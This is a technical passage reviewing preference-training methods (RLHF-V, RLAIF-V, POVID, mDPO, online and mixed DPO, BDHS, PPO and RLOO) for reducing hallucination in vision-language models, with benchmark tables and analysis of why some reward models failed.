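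Here *U* is the set of unchanged tokens and *C* the set of tokens in corrected segments. RLHF-V used γ = 5 and β = 0.5. If each word of the caption is one token, the color accounts for 29% of the weight (5/17) instead of 8% (1/13). Dividing by *N* prevents an answer from getting a larger score just because it is longer.

### How much the corrections achieved

The starting model was Muffin, a 13B vision-language model. The paper's main claim is a 34.8% reduction in hallucination, but that figure covers only hallucinated objects on MHumanEval, a set of 146 questions on which people check the model's answers. The share of answers with a hallucinated object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, and the share with a hallucination of any kind fell by about a quarter. On Object HalBench, which counts only common objects, the share of answers with a hallucinated object fell much further, from 50.5% to 12.2%.

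Preference training was not responsible for all of this. The team first fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a dataset of short questions with human-written answers. Their ablation on MHumanEval separates the steps:

| Training | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% | 74.7% |
| VQAv2 fine-tuning only | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 65.1% |
| VQAv2, then ordinary DPO on corrections | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 57.5% |
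| VQAv2, then dense DPO on corrections | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% | 55.5% |

Half of the overall drop in hallucinations came with training on VQAv2, before the model had seen any corrections. The drop in object hallucinations came entirely with DPO, though. Giving extra weight to the corrected words made little difference. The two-point difference amounts to three answers out of 146, and ordinary DPO did better on numbers. Most of the benefit evidently comes from the corrections themselves.

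Yu and colleagues stress that RLHF-V beat LLaVA-RLHF with far fewer labels. LLaVA-RLHF, trained on 10,000 comparisons, hallucinated in 72.6% of its MHumanEval answers, and RLHF-V in 55.5%. The two models also differ in starting point, supervised data and training algorithm, so this result does not isolate the value of a label. In a closer test, they replaced RLHF-V's corrections with 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's comparisons. The resulting model had a hallucination rate similar to that of a model trained on only 200 corrections.

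That is good evidence that a correction is more useful than a choice between two answers, but probably not eleven times more useful. At an average of 2.65 corrected segments per answer, 200 answers contain about 530 corrections, and writing a correction takes more work than making a choice. The corrections also had the advantage of being made to Muffin's own answers, while the comparisons were between answers written by LLaVA.

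RLHF-V may also hallucinate less partly because it describes less. GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per answer as RLHF-V, with a similar response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench (13.6%). RLHF-V scored 75.3 for detailed description on LLaVA-Bench, down from Muffin's 79.7, although GPT-4 rated RLHF-V's MMHal-Bench answers as more informative than Muffin's.

Fine-tuning the model on 1,200 long descriptions by GPT-4V made it mention 1.8 times as many objects and raised its overall hallucination rate from 55.5% to 75.3%. This fits the earlier argument that imitation teaches a model to state details it cannot detect in the image.

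### RLAIF-V: checking answers claim by claim

Corrections are expensive, and they target the mistakes of the model that wrote the original answers. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the public RLHF-V dataset contained no answers from LLaVA-1.5 7B, the model they wanted to improve. Muffin had written 38.7% of the answers and the original LLaVA 28.8%. Across the eight question types of MMHal-Bench, the scores of these two models barely correlated with those of LLaVA-1.5. This suggests that the models have trouble with different types of questions, though the evidence is weak because each type has only 12 questions.

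RLAIF-V therefore starts by sampling several answers to the same prompt from the model itself, changing only the random seed. The answers share a style, which leaves fewer superficial differences for DPO to learn. A language model then splits each answer into separate factual claims, leaving out opinions, and turns each claim into a yes/no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"

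An open vision-language model, the labeler, looks at the image and answers each question. The program compares the probabilities the labeler gives to "yes" and "no". An answer's score is

$$S=-\,\big|\{c:\;p_{\mathrm{no}}(c)>p_{\mathrm{yes}}(c)\}\big|,$$

or minus the number of claims *c* that the labeler rejects. An answer with ten claims, of which two are rejected, scores −2. Any two answers to the same prompt with different scores can form a pair, with the higher-scoring one preferred. The program draws at most two pairs per prompt at random, which saves training time at little cost in performance.

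Splitting an answer into claims makes the labeler's task easier. When Yu and colleagues asked an open model to rate whole answers instead, both the preference data and the trained model were worse. The way claim ratings are combined into a score also matters. Human evaluators agreed with 96.7% of the preference pairs when the score was the number of claims rejected, and with 83.3% when it was the share rejected. After training, the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 13.3% using the number and 27.1% using the share. Part of that gap may be due to shorter answers, which make fewer claims and so have fewer chances to lose points.

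### What each round adds

RLAIF-V uses iterative DPO, with four rounds of 4,000 prompts each. Fresh samples contain the errors that the model still makes after the previous round. But each round also uses new prompts, so improvement between rounds would not by itself show that the fresh samples help.

For LLaVA-1.5 7B, with the 34B LLaVA-NeXT as labeler, the whole process took 54 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Data collection took 48 hours and DPO took six. Training with an offline update rule can therefore still take a lot of compute when the answers have to be sampled and checked.

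Object hallucination on Object HalBench fell by 80.7% relative to LLaVA-1.5. In a second experiment, the 12B model OmniLMM acted as its own labeler, and its object hallucination fell by 76.8%. After training, 35.6% of its answers on MHumanEval contained hallucinations, compared with 45.9% for GPT-4V.

The gain was smaller on RefoMB, a broader test the team wrote, with questions that also cover text in images, relations and reasoning. GPT-4 uses a long, human-checked description of the image to judge whether an answer is more trustworthy than GPT-4V's. On the 261 test questions, LLaVA-1.5's win rate rose from 36.8% to 44.4%. RLAIF-V is evidently better at removing invented household objects than other kinds of error.

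Yu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of data by training LLaVA-1.5 on the prompts from the RLHF-V dataset. Pairs of LLaVA-1.5's own answers worked better than the human corrections. Replacing only the preferred answers with human-corrected ones also gave worse results, even though the corrected answers were more accurate. The team suspects that the model learned superficial differences between its own writing and the annotators' text. But the annotators had corrected other models' answers, so the experiment does not show how well corrections of LLaVA-1.5's own mistakes would have worked.

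The answers also don't have to come from the model being trained. Preference pairs from OmniLMM's first round reduced hallucination in four other models, including LLaVA-1.5, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM. One possible reason is that OmniLMM and LLaVA-1.5 have similar weaknesses. Their scores across the MMHal-Bench question types correlated at 0.81.

### When both answers contain the same error

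If LLaVA-1.5 wrongly calls the woman's umbrella red in every sampled caption, the captions differ only in their other mistakes. A caption with a red umbrella and two dogs ranks above one with a red umbrella and three dogs. DPO teaches the model the number of dogs, but "red" appears in both captions, so its terms in the loss nearly cancel. If all the captions have the same number of rejected claims, the prompt produces no pair.

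Ranking captions by their number of errors can also reinforce an error. A caption whose only mistake is calling the blue umbrella red ranks above one that gets the color right but invents a car and a bicycle. Training on this pair makes "red" more likely. Later rounds can reverse this only if the model sometimes writes "blue", whereas a human correction supplies the word directly. Yang and colleagues regard shared hallucinations as the reason RLAIF-V needs so much data and several rounds.

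Like LLaVA-RLHF's reward model, the labeler may share the model's mistakes. This risk is greatest when a model labels its own answers, although a direct question, such as one about color, may reveal an error that the model made while writing freely. Adding RLHF-V's corrections to RLAIF-V's self-generated pairs reduced object hallucination further.

### POVID: errors the model may never make

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) designed POVID to avoid pairs in which both answers are wrong. In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, they paired LLaVA's training answers with copies to which GPT-4V had added errors. For descriptions, GPT-4V added objects that often occur with those in the image, changed relations between objects or altered attributes. For example, one photograph shows two men in a small boat with a television on board, and the rejected description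 adds fishing poles.

LLaVA-1.5 might never have mentioned fishing poles in this image. If the probability of mentioning them was already close to zero, lowering it further makes no difference a user would notice. The mistakes the model does make may not appear in any pair. Yang and colleagues make this objection to all methods that inject errors. POVID's preferred answers are also less reliable than assumed, since GPT-4 wrote them without seeing the images.

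Zhou and colleagues partly anticipated the problem. In a second stage, they add noise to the image and have the model predict each next word from the noisy image and the preceding words of the preferred answer. If those words mention a knife, for example, moderate noise can make "fork" more likely than "plate", even though the image shows a plate. The predicted words form an additional rejected answer. The current model makes these predictions during training, so this stage is partly online and targets the model's own tendencies.

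In POVID's tests on LLaVA-1.5 7B, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 66.8% to 39.6% with injected errors alone, to 50.4% with noisy images alone and to 31.8% with both. Injected errors therefore helped, even if many were errors the model would not have made. In the same tests, DPO on the RLHF-V data lowered the share only to 44.6%. Training POVID took about six hours on one A100.

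Other measurements are less favorable to POVID. *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists results from other papers in which POVID lowered LLaVA-1.5's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench only from 53.6% to 48.1% and raised its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 54% to 56%. Different prompts may explain some of the disagreement, but POVID's lead over RLHF-V remains uncertain.

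### Learning the preference without the image

All these methods assume that DPO learns which answer fits the image. Wang and colleagues tested this by training two copies of Bunny, a 3B vision-language model, on the same 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, the dataset with answers from 12 models. One copy was trained with the images and the other without them. The two scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, with the copy trained without images slightly ahead.

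The DPO loss falls whenever the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, whatever the cause. If preferred answers tend to be more cautious or better organized, the model can learn those traits from the text alone.

The remedy, mDPO, adds pairs in which only the image differs. Let *m* be the original image, *q* the prompt and *m′* a random crop of less than 20% of the image. The additional loss is

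$$L_{\mathrm{image}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid m',q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m',q)}\right).$$

The answer *y_w* is the same in both terms. If training makes its style more likely regardless of the image, both terms rise equally and the change cancels out, so training can reduce this loss only by making the answer's probability depend on the image.

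A third loss addresses another weakness of DPO, which is that the preferred answer can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. It compares the preferred answer's implied reward with a fixed value δ:

$$L_{\mathrm{anchor}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m,q)}-\delta\right).$$

With δ = 0, the default, this discourages the model from making the preferred answer less likely than it was under the reference model. mDPO minimizes the sum of the ordinary DPO loss and these two. Wang and colleagues compared it with ordinary DPO on the same 10,000 pairs:

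| Model | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench response rate | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | 58% | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| Bunny with DPO | 56% | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| Bunny with mDPO | 42% | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 57% | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with DPO | 65% | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with mDPO | 54% | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

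Bunny's hallucination rates fell, but its coverage also fell by eight points, so some of the improvement may come from describing less. LLaVA-1.5's coverage did not fall below its starting level, so its ten-point drop in hallucination on AMBER is more convincing.

The image pairs contributed most of the gain. Bunny's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 40.3% without them, 34.3% without the anchor, and 27.0% with both. Using an unrelated image as the rejected one gave a rate of 40.7%, probably because the model could tell the two images apart too easily to learn much about details.

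The experiment without images used one small model and one 96-question benchmark, and its pairs came from models with very different writing styles. RLHF-V and RLAIF-V pairs contain fewer stylistic clues, so DPO on them may depend more on the image. But a model can still learn shortcuts from the text, such as not mentioning a fork beside a plate, whether or not the picture shows one.

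## Offline, online and mixed DPO on one model: Apple's study

RLHF-V, RLAIF-V and POVID differ in starting model, prompts and pairs, so we cannot tell from their published scores whether answers sampled during training work better than stored ones. In 2024 Amirloo and colleagues removed one of these differences by training the same model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, in all their main experiments. They ran DPO on stored pairs, on pairs sampled during training, and on a mixture of the two, and found that the best option depended on the dataset.

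### Stored pairs, fresh pairs and a mixture

The offline runs used the POVID and RLHF-V datasets as published, with about 17,000 and 5,700 pairs respectively. The online runs used only the images and prompts from those datasets. The policy generated two new answers to each prompt, and the larger LLaVA-1.6-34B chose between them.

This recipe comes from work on text models. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a small version of Google's PaLM 2 write the answers and a large version judge them. Human raters preferred the online model's summaries in 64% of comparisons and the offline model's in 8%, with ties in the rest. On a helpfulness test, the split was 59% to 20%. Fresh sampling was not the only difference, because the offline runs learned from human preferences and the online runs from PaLM 2's.

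Apple's judge receives the image, the question and both answers. Its instructions make hallucination the main criterion but also ask for helpful information. In one example, the question is how many people are in the pool, but the photograph shows a surfer at sea. The judge prefers the answer that points out this is the ocean over the one that places a young man in the pool. The team also tried giving the judge a correct reference answer, much as Fact-RLHF gave its reward model captions, but saw no significant change. They suspect that the open models they used were poor at following multi-part instructions.

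Mixed DPO chooses at random between the two sources. With a stored pair (*y_w*, *y_l*) and a fresh pair (*ỹ_w*, *ỹ_l*), the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{mixed}}=\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\tilde y_w,\tilde y_l),$$

where α is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Apple used *p* = 0.5, so about half the training examples were stored pairs.

### What each method gained

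In the table, MMHal-Bench-V is the version of MMHal-Bench in which the judge is given the image, and LLaVA-Bench measures helpfulness. Higher is better in every column.

| Training | Dataset | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 86.41 | 2.71 | 78.96 | 68.1% |
| Offline DPO | POVID | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.63 | 73.5% |
| Online DPO | POVID | 86.49 | 2.94 | 82.61 | 68.5% |
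| Mixed DPO | POVID | 88.03 | 3.10 | 82.75 | 74.5% |
| Offline DPO | RLHF-V | 83.86 | 3.26 | 70.58 | 64.3% |
| Online DPO | RLHF-V | 85.40 | 3.27 | 79.66 | 68.1% |
| Mixed DPO | RLHF-V | 85.57 | 3.16 | 78.46 | 67.8% |

With POVID, offline DPO did better than online DPO on both hallucination tests but worse on LLaVA-Bench. Offline DPO also raised coverage by five points, so its gains did not come from describing less. Mixed DPO kept most of both advantages.

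With RLHF-V, offline and online DPO reached the same MMHal-Bench-V score, but offline DPO lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by eight points and coverage by four, while online DPO lowered neither. Mixing in the stored pairs had no clear benefit here.

Some of these gaps are too small to trust. LLaVA-Bench has only 60 questions about 24 images, according to *See Different, Think Better* (2025). Offline DPO's lead of 0.13 on MMHal-Bench-V is a total of about 12 points over 96 answers, so four answers scoring three points higher would produce it. A language model scores both benchmarks, and *Measuring the Measurers* reports slightly lower agreement between repeated runs for free-form tests scored this way. The untrained model's LLaVA-Bench score is 78.96 in one of Apple's tables and 80.85 in others. When the team trained on 5,000 of the RLHF-V pairs instead of all 5,700, the MMHal-Bench-V score rose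 from 3.26 to 3.35.

The nine-point difference in helpfulness on RLHF-V is well outside that range, and the difference on POPE with POVID probably is too, since POPE has thousands of questions. The 0.13 difference is within the range.

Amirloo and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes, numbers of training passes and values of β, and reported the best result for each method. They did not report repeated runs with different random seeds, so readers can't tell how much chance affected each best result. The comparison used only a 7B model trained with LoRA, so the ranking might change with a larger model or full fine-tuning.

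Apple's researchers also didn't report GPU-hours. Online DPO generates two answers per prompt and runs a 34B judge on each pair. They searched a range of three to seven passes over POVID's 17,000 prompts, so a fully online run would need roughly 50,000 to 120,000 judgements. Offline DPO reuses the same 17,000 pairs on each pass, so it needs fewer labels for the same number of prompts.

### Why the dataset mattered

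A POVID pair contrasts a preferred answer with a hallucinated one. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the question is whether a person is standing next to water. The preferred answer says yes and describes a sunset over a lake. The rejected answer keeps the same format, but GPT-4V has replaced the lake with a snowy field and changed the answer to no. The model can learn little from this pair besides the factual difference.

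When two answers sampled from LLaVA-1.6 are both accurate or both contain the same error, they may differ only in detail or organization, but the judge still has to pick one. If it prefers the more informative answer, training on its choices would raise the LLaVA-Bench score without reducing hallucination, which is roughly what happened with the POVID prompts. Amirloo and colleagues also suspect that fresh samples do not always give a strong signal about hallucination.

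A later experiment on LLaVA-1.5 7B supports this. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, sampled five answers per prompt and used a trained classifier to mark each as clean or hallucinated. They kept only prompts that produced at least one of each, which removed nearly half the data. Training on the filtered pairs lowered the model's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 50% to 34%, while training without the filter raised it to 65%. The unfiltered pairs did help on Object HalBench, where they reduced the share of responses containing hallucinations from 48.7% to 19.0%, but the filtered pairs reduced it further, to 13.7%. Apple's paper describes no such filter for online DPO.

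RLHF-V's corrections also isolate errors, and offline DPO on them raised the MMHal-Bench-V score. But training on other models' corrected text probably also made LLaVA-1.6's answers terser, as the lower coverage suggests. POVID's preferred answers come from LLaVA's own fine-tuning data, and online pairs contain only the policy's own text, so neither would have the same effect.

The prompts also seem to matter. Online DPO does not use the stored answers, yet it scored 2.94 on MMHal-Bench-V with POVID's prompts and 3.27 with RLHF-V's. That gap is larger than either gap between online and offline DPO. It may exist because LLaVA-1.6 had already been trained on POVID's images and questions.

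A separate offline experiment fits this explanation. Amirloo and colleagues took highly ranked answers from VLFeedback and had GPT-4 insert plausible errors to create the rejected answers. Training on 5,000 such pairs gave an MMHal-Bench-V score of 3.33 with varied prompts and 2.96 with prompts from LLaVA's fine-tuning data. The team did not consider new prompts a substantial benefit, because the familiar ones did better on POPE and coverage, and their lower MMHal-Bench-V score may be due to longer answers.

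The run with varied prompts also scored 86.65 on LLaVA-Bench, so it beat every online DPO run on both hallucination and helpfulness by these two measures. However, its score on MM-Vet, a test of knowledge and visual reasoning, fell from 43.9 to 38.0. The inserted errors had to be believable, because the trained model did worse when the team used a weaker model to insert them or left obvious signs of tampering.

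### Other ways to get the benefit of mixing

Mixed DPO looks like the best choice for POVID, but some of the helpfulness it preserved may come from training on fewer stored pairs, not just from the fresh answers. Half its examples are fresh, so it uses fewer stored pairs than offline DPO does. When Amirloo and colleagues ran offline DPO on a random 5,000 of the POVID pairs, the LLaVA-Bench score was 81.89 instead of 78.63, close to the mixed result. The MMHal-Bench-V score was lower, at 2.93.

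Changing the loss worked about as well as adding fresh answers. Let Δ be the log(π/π_ref) of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss, −log σ(βΔ), keeps falling as Δ grows, so training always has some incentive to push the two answers further apart. An alternative called SLiC uses

$$L_{\mathrm{SLiC}}=\max(0,\;1-\beta\Delta),$$

which reaches zero once Δ equals 1/β and then stops pushing. On the full set of stored POVID pairs, with no sampling and no judge, SLiC scored 88.28 on POPE, 3.15 on MMHal-Bench-V and 81.99 on LLaVA-Bench, with coverage of 74.3%. Those figures are almost the same as mixed DPO's. IPO, another offline loss, has a fixed target for Δ. It scored 3.11 on MMHal-Bench-V and 82.34 on LLaVA-Bench, though with lower coverage (69.8%).

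A plausible explanation is that offline DPO kept separating the POVID pairs after the model had learned what distinguished them, and its general answers got worse as a result. Pairs generated during training would limit that damage, as would a loss that stops separating a pair once the gap is large enough. Apple did not test this explanation, but if it is right, a developer with pairs like POVID's could get most of the benefit from such a loss, without generating and judging new responses.

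Developers still combine the two kinds of training. The 70B version of the open model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) went through offline DPO and then online DPO, but both stages used only text.

### The strength of the judge

Online DPO depends on the judge's ability to spot the better answer. Amirloo and colleagues tested two judges on held-out pairs from the public datasets. LLaVA-1.6-34B agreed with the existing label on 98.6% of POVID pairs, 93.9% of RLHF-V pairs and 90.9% of VLFeedback pairs. The 7B model agreed on 93.0%, 81.9% and 79.1%. Both judges agreed most often on POVID, whose errors were inserted, and least often on VLFeedback, which pairs answers from various models. Two answers from the same policy may be even harder to judge.

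Apple's researchers then ran online DPO on the POVID prompts with each judge. With the 34B judge, the MMHal-Bench-V score rose from 2.75 to 2.94. When the 7B model judged answers from its own policy, the score fell slightly, to 2.72. LLaVA-Bench still rose slightly, from 80.85 to 81.55, compared with 82.61 under the larger judge. A weak judge apparently recognizes more helpful answers more easily than more accurate ones, though each result comes from a single run.

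This does not rule out self-judging. In RLAIF-V, OmniLMM hallucinated less after training on its own labels, which it produced by checking one claim at a time instead of comparing whole answers. Amirloo and colleagues mention that approach as a way to get useful supervision from weaker models. A newer method, *IRIS* (2026), ranks the model's answers by DPO's implied reward instead of asking the model to judge them.

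A separate judge can also cause problems. In a text-only experiment in *CroCo* (2026), a trained reward model scored 16 sampled answers per prompt. Offline DPO gained about 0.6 over the starting model and held that gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of that model's score. The proposed explanation is that an online policy keeps finding answers that exploit the reward model's biases, whereas offline training uses the reward model's scores only once, to build the dataset. Fresh answers still have the advantage of exposing more of the policy's current mistakes.

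### Making the rejected answer without a judge

Amirloo and colleagues also devised bias-driven hallucination sampling (BDHS), a method that needs no judge. It takes an answer from LLaVA's fine-tuning data as the preferred one and has the model write a hallucinated version of it. BDHS provokes hallucination by hiding most of the image, so the model has to rely on what usually appears in such a description.

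The language model receives the image as a long series of vectors, and for each attempt the program hides each vector with a probability of 99%. LLaVA-1.6 encodes images with a lot of redundancy, so the remaining vectors can be enough for a realistic guess. The program then cuts each sentence of the preferred answer at a random point and has the model finish it. Each new sentence starts again from the original text, which keeps the model's answer similar in structure to the preferred one. If a sentence opens with "yes" or "no", the program swaps the word half the time.

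Some completions merely rephrase the original, so a separate model compares the meaning of the two answers, and the program tries again if they are too similar. After four failed attempts, the model writes a whole answer without following the original. In one example, the preferred answer identifies Big Ben and the rejected one describes a church steeple. POVID's noisy images were less reliable in Apple's tests. Its word-by-word predictions could produce nonsense such as "blue. red.", and when the model wrote freely from a noisy image, its answer often mentioned the blur.

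The model can generate these rejected answers once before training, or the current policy can generate them during training. The team compared the two methods on 5,000 POVID prompts.

| Rejected answers | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 68.1% |
| GPT-4V's inserted errors | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 71.8% |
| BDHS, offline | 88.75 | 2.71 | 86.33 | 75.6% |
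| BDHS, online | 88.83 | 2.99 | 85.03 | 74.1% |
| GPT-4V and offline BDHS | 88.56 | 2.72 | 85.35 | 75.1% |
| GPT-4V and online BDHS | 88.38 | 2.81 | 84.01 | 74.0% |

Offline BDHS made the model's answers more complete and more helpful but did not improve its MMHal-Bench-V score. Online BDHS scored 0.28 higher than the offline version on that benchmark but 1.3 points lower on LLaVA-Bench. With GPT-4V's errors added, the online version led by only 0.09, which could easily be noise.

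This is the study's cleanest test of whether using answers from the current model helps. Both versions use the same images, prompts, preferred answers and loss, and neither uses a judge. They differ mainly in whether the rejected answers come from the starting model or the current one. The result suggests that keeping the rejected answers up to date helps somewhat. Because the preferred answers are fixed, the comparison does not test whether the model would also benefit from learning from its own best answers.

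## Why PPO collapsed in one study and not in another

Besides the online runs with the DPO loss described so far, Amirloo and colleagues at Apple trained LLaVA-1.6-7B with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and the simpler, related RLOO. The policy's answers collapsed under both algorithms when the reward model was trained on POVID. With a reward model trained on VLFeedback, both algorithms trained stably, but neither reliably beat offline DPO. LLaVA-RLHF's PPO runs had finished without a collapse a year earlier, although their reward model was trained on only 10,000 comparisons.

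### Apple's four runs

All four runs used POVID's images and prompts, and both reward models started from LLaVA-1.6-7B.

| Training | Reward model's data | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 68.1% |
| Offline DPO on POVID | none | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.05 | 73.5% |
| PPO | POVID | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
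| RLOO | POVID | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| PPO | VLFeedback | 87.54 | 3.09 | 80.17 | 67.2% |
| RLOO | VLFeedback | 87.17 | 2.72 | 78.72 | 64.6% |

PPO led DPO on MMHal-Bench-V by about two points in total over 96 answers, so the two are level. DPO did slightly better on POPE, and the share of objects in the image that it mentioned was six percentage points higher. RLOO scored just below the untrained model on MMHal-Bench-V and lost more than three points of coverage.

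PPO with the VLFeedback reward model improved on its starting model by 0.34 on MMHal-Bench-V. But it needed a reward model trained on 80,000 items to match what DPO achieved with 17,000 pairs from POVID. The unusable reward model was trained on those same pairs, so POVID evidently contains a useful signal that DPO can extract but that PPO could not get through the reward model.

### How RLOO does without a value model

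RLOO stands for "REINFORCE leave-one-out". REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, makes each sampled answer more or less likely in proportion to its reward minus some baseline. RLOO samples *k* answers to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the other answers as the baseline for each one:

$$\hat A_i=R(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(x,y_j),\qquad R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

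Suppose the policy writes four descriptions of a park, with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. Each description's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three. The description with a reward of 6 gets 6 − 2 = +4, and the one with a reward of 3 gets 3 − 3 = 0. Those with rewards of 2 and 1 get about −1.3 and −2.7. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that leaving an answer's own reward out of its baseline keeps the estimate of the policy's gradient unbiased. GRPO also compares answers within a group, and differs mainly in how it applies the KL penalty and whether it clips updates.

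RLOO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If the worst description mentions an imaginary bench, RLOO makes every word in that description less likely, including the correct ones. PPO's value model can in principle assign the penalty to "bench", but it is another large model to hold in memory and train. RLOO doesn't need a value model, but it has to generate several answers to each prompt.

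In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that language models rarely need PPO's extra components. A pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few plausible next words, so its updates are less erratic than those of a policy that starts from random behavior. When they varied PPO's λ setting on a text dialogue task, the reward was highest at λ = 1, where PPO depends least on its value model. Clipping affected fewer than 5% of updates, and removing it did no harm.

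On the same task, GPT-4 judged the finished 7B Llama models' answers against the dataset's own preferred answers. RLOO's answers won 64.1% of the time, compared with 61.9% for DPO and 32.0% for PPO. PPO's answers had shrunk to an average of about 16 tokens.

In Apple's study, by contrast, PPO beat RLOO by 0.37 on MMHal-Bench-V. But RLOO used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, about 21 times PPO's, and the two runs also differed in batch size and number of passes over the prompts. Amirloo and colleagues concluded that neither algorithm was clearly better.

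### What the POVID reward model had learned

Before the reinforcement learning runs, Apple's team tested each reward model on held-out answer pairs from three datasets. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the preferred answer higher, so guessing would give 50%.

| Starting model | Trained on | POVID pairs | RLHF-V pairs | VLFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POVID | 99% | 24% | 56% |
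| LLaVA-1.5-7B | RLHF-V | 12% | 86% | 52% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POVID and RLHF-V | 98% | 76% | 53% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLFeedback | 61% | 54% | 81% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | POVID | 99% | 34% | 59% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | POVID and RLHF-V | 97% | 68% | 63% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | VLFeedback | 76% | 53% | 82% |

The LLaVA-1.6 reward model trained on POVID correctly ranked 99% of POVID's pairs but only 34% of RLHF-V's. A model that had learned nothing transferable would score about 50%, so this one had learned something that made it usually choose the wrong response on RLHF-V.

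The likely cause is how the two datasets were made. In POVID, the rejected answer is an edited copy of the preferred one, while in RLHF-V the preferred answer is an edited copy of the rejected one. A reward model that merely favors unedited text would do very well on POVID and very badly on RLHF-V, and one that favors edited text would do the reverse. The reward model trained on RLHF-V fits the second pattern, with 86% accuracy on its own pairs and 12% on POVID's. Amirloo and colleagues suspect an explanation of this kind. Training on both datasets removes the shortcut, and it raised the LLaVA-1.6 model's accuracy on RLHF-V from 34% to 68%.

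LLaVA-1.6-7B could have done better without any preference training. As a judge, it agreed with 81.9% of RLHF-V's labels. Judging two answers side by side is easier than scoring them separately, so the comparison somewhat favors the judge. Still, it suggests that the model could detect many of these errors and that training on POVID taught it an easier cue instead. The reward models trained for 4,000 steps with batches of 32, or 128,000 pairs including repeats. If POVID training followed the same schedule, the model saw each pair seven or eight times.

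A cue like this doesn't help in reinforcement learning, because nobody has edited the policy's rollouts. The reward model still gives them different scores, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely whatever the reason for the score. As the policy changes, it produces text unlike anything in POVID, and the scores become even less meaningful. DPO may learn the same cue, but it trains only on the stored answers and doesn't generate new text and reward it for matching the cue. That would explain how the same pairs could work for DPO and fail as a source of reward, although Apple's team did not test this explanation.

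RLOO's reputation for robustness doesn't contradict this. Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the rewards and found that RLOO was much more robust to it than a method that trains only on the best-scoring answer, but they did not study what happens when a policy exploits a reward model's mistakes. Random errors partly cancel over many samples, whereas a consistent preference for the wrong feature does not.

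VLFeedback differs from POVID in size, in variety and in its pairs, which come from ranking answers that models wrote. Apple's experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. LLaVA-RLHF suggests that size matters less than the type of pair, since its 10,000 comparisons were between the supervised model's own answers. This evidence is weak, because LLaVA-RLHF's reward model was also larger and, in the final version, received captions.

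Stable training also doesn't mean the reward model detected hallucinations well. The one trained on VLFeedback was right on only 53% of RLHF-V's pairs, in which the two responses often differ by a single corrected detail. This may be why PPO did no better than DPO.

### Ruling out the value model and the batch size

Apple's PPO used a single GPU and batches of 32 answers, while Sun and colleagues used batches of 512. Averaging over 16 times as many answers cuts the random error in an update to a quarter, so the small batches are an obvious possible cause of the collapse. The value model could also be a cause.

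| Run | Reward model's pairs | Value model | Batch size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF, PPO | Policy's own answers, ranked | Yes | 512 | Stable |
| Apple, PPO | VLFeedback: models' answers, ranked | Yes | 32 | Stable |
| Apple, RLOO | VLFeedback: models' answers, ranked | No | 256 | Stable |
| Apple, PPO | POVID: original and edited copy | Yes | 32 | Collapsed |
| Apple, RLOO | POVID: original and edited copy | No | 256 | Collapsed |

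Neither the value model nor the batch size can fully explain the collapse. RLOO has no value model, yet it also collapsed, even with a batch size of 256, while PPO with a batch size of 32 was stable under the VLFeedback reward model. Of the differences in the table, only the reward model's data separates the runs that collapsed from those that did not.

Another multimodal PPO run supports this reading. Zang and colleagues trained their reward model on a broad mixture of text, image and video preferences, including VLFeedback and RLAIF-V, and PPO improved their model's instruction following and open-ended conversation. Like Sun and colleagues, they started the value model from the reward model, so training can succeed with that starting point, at least for ordinary chat answers.

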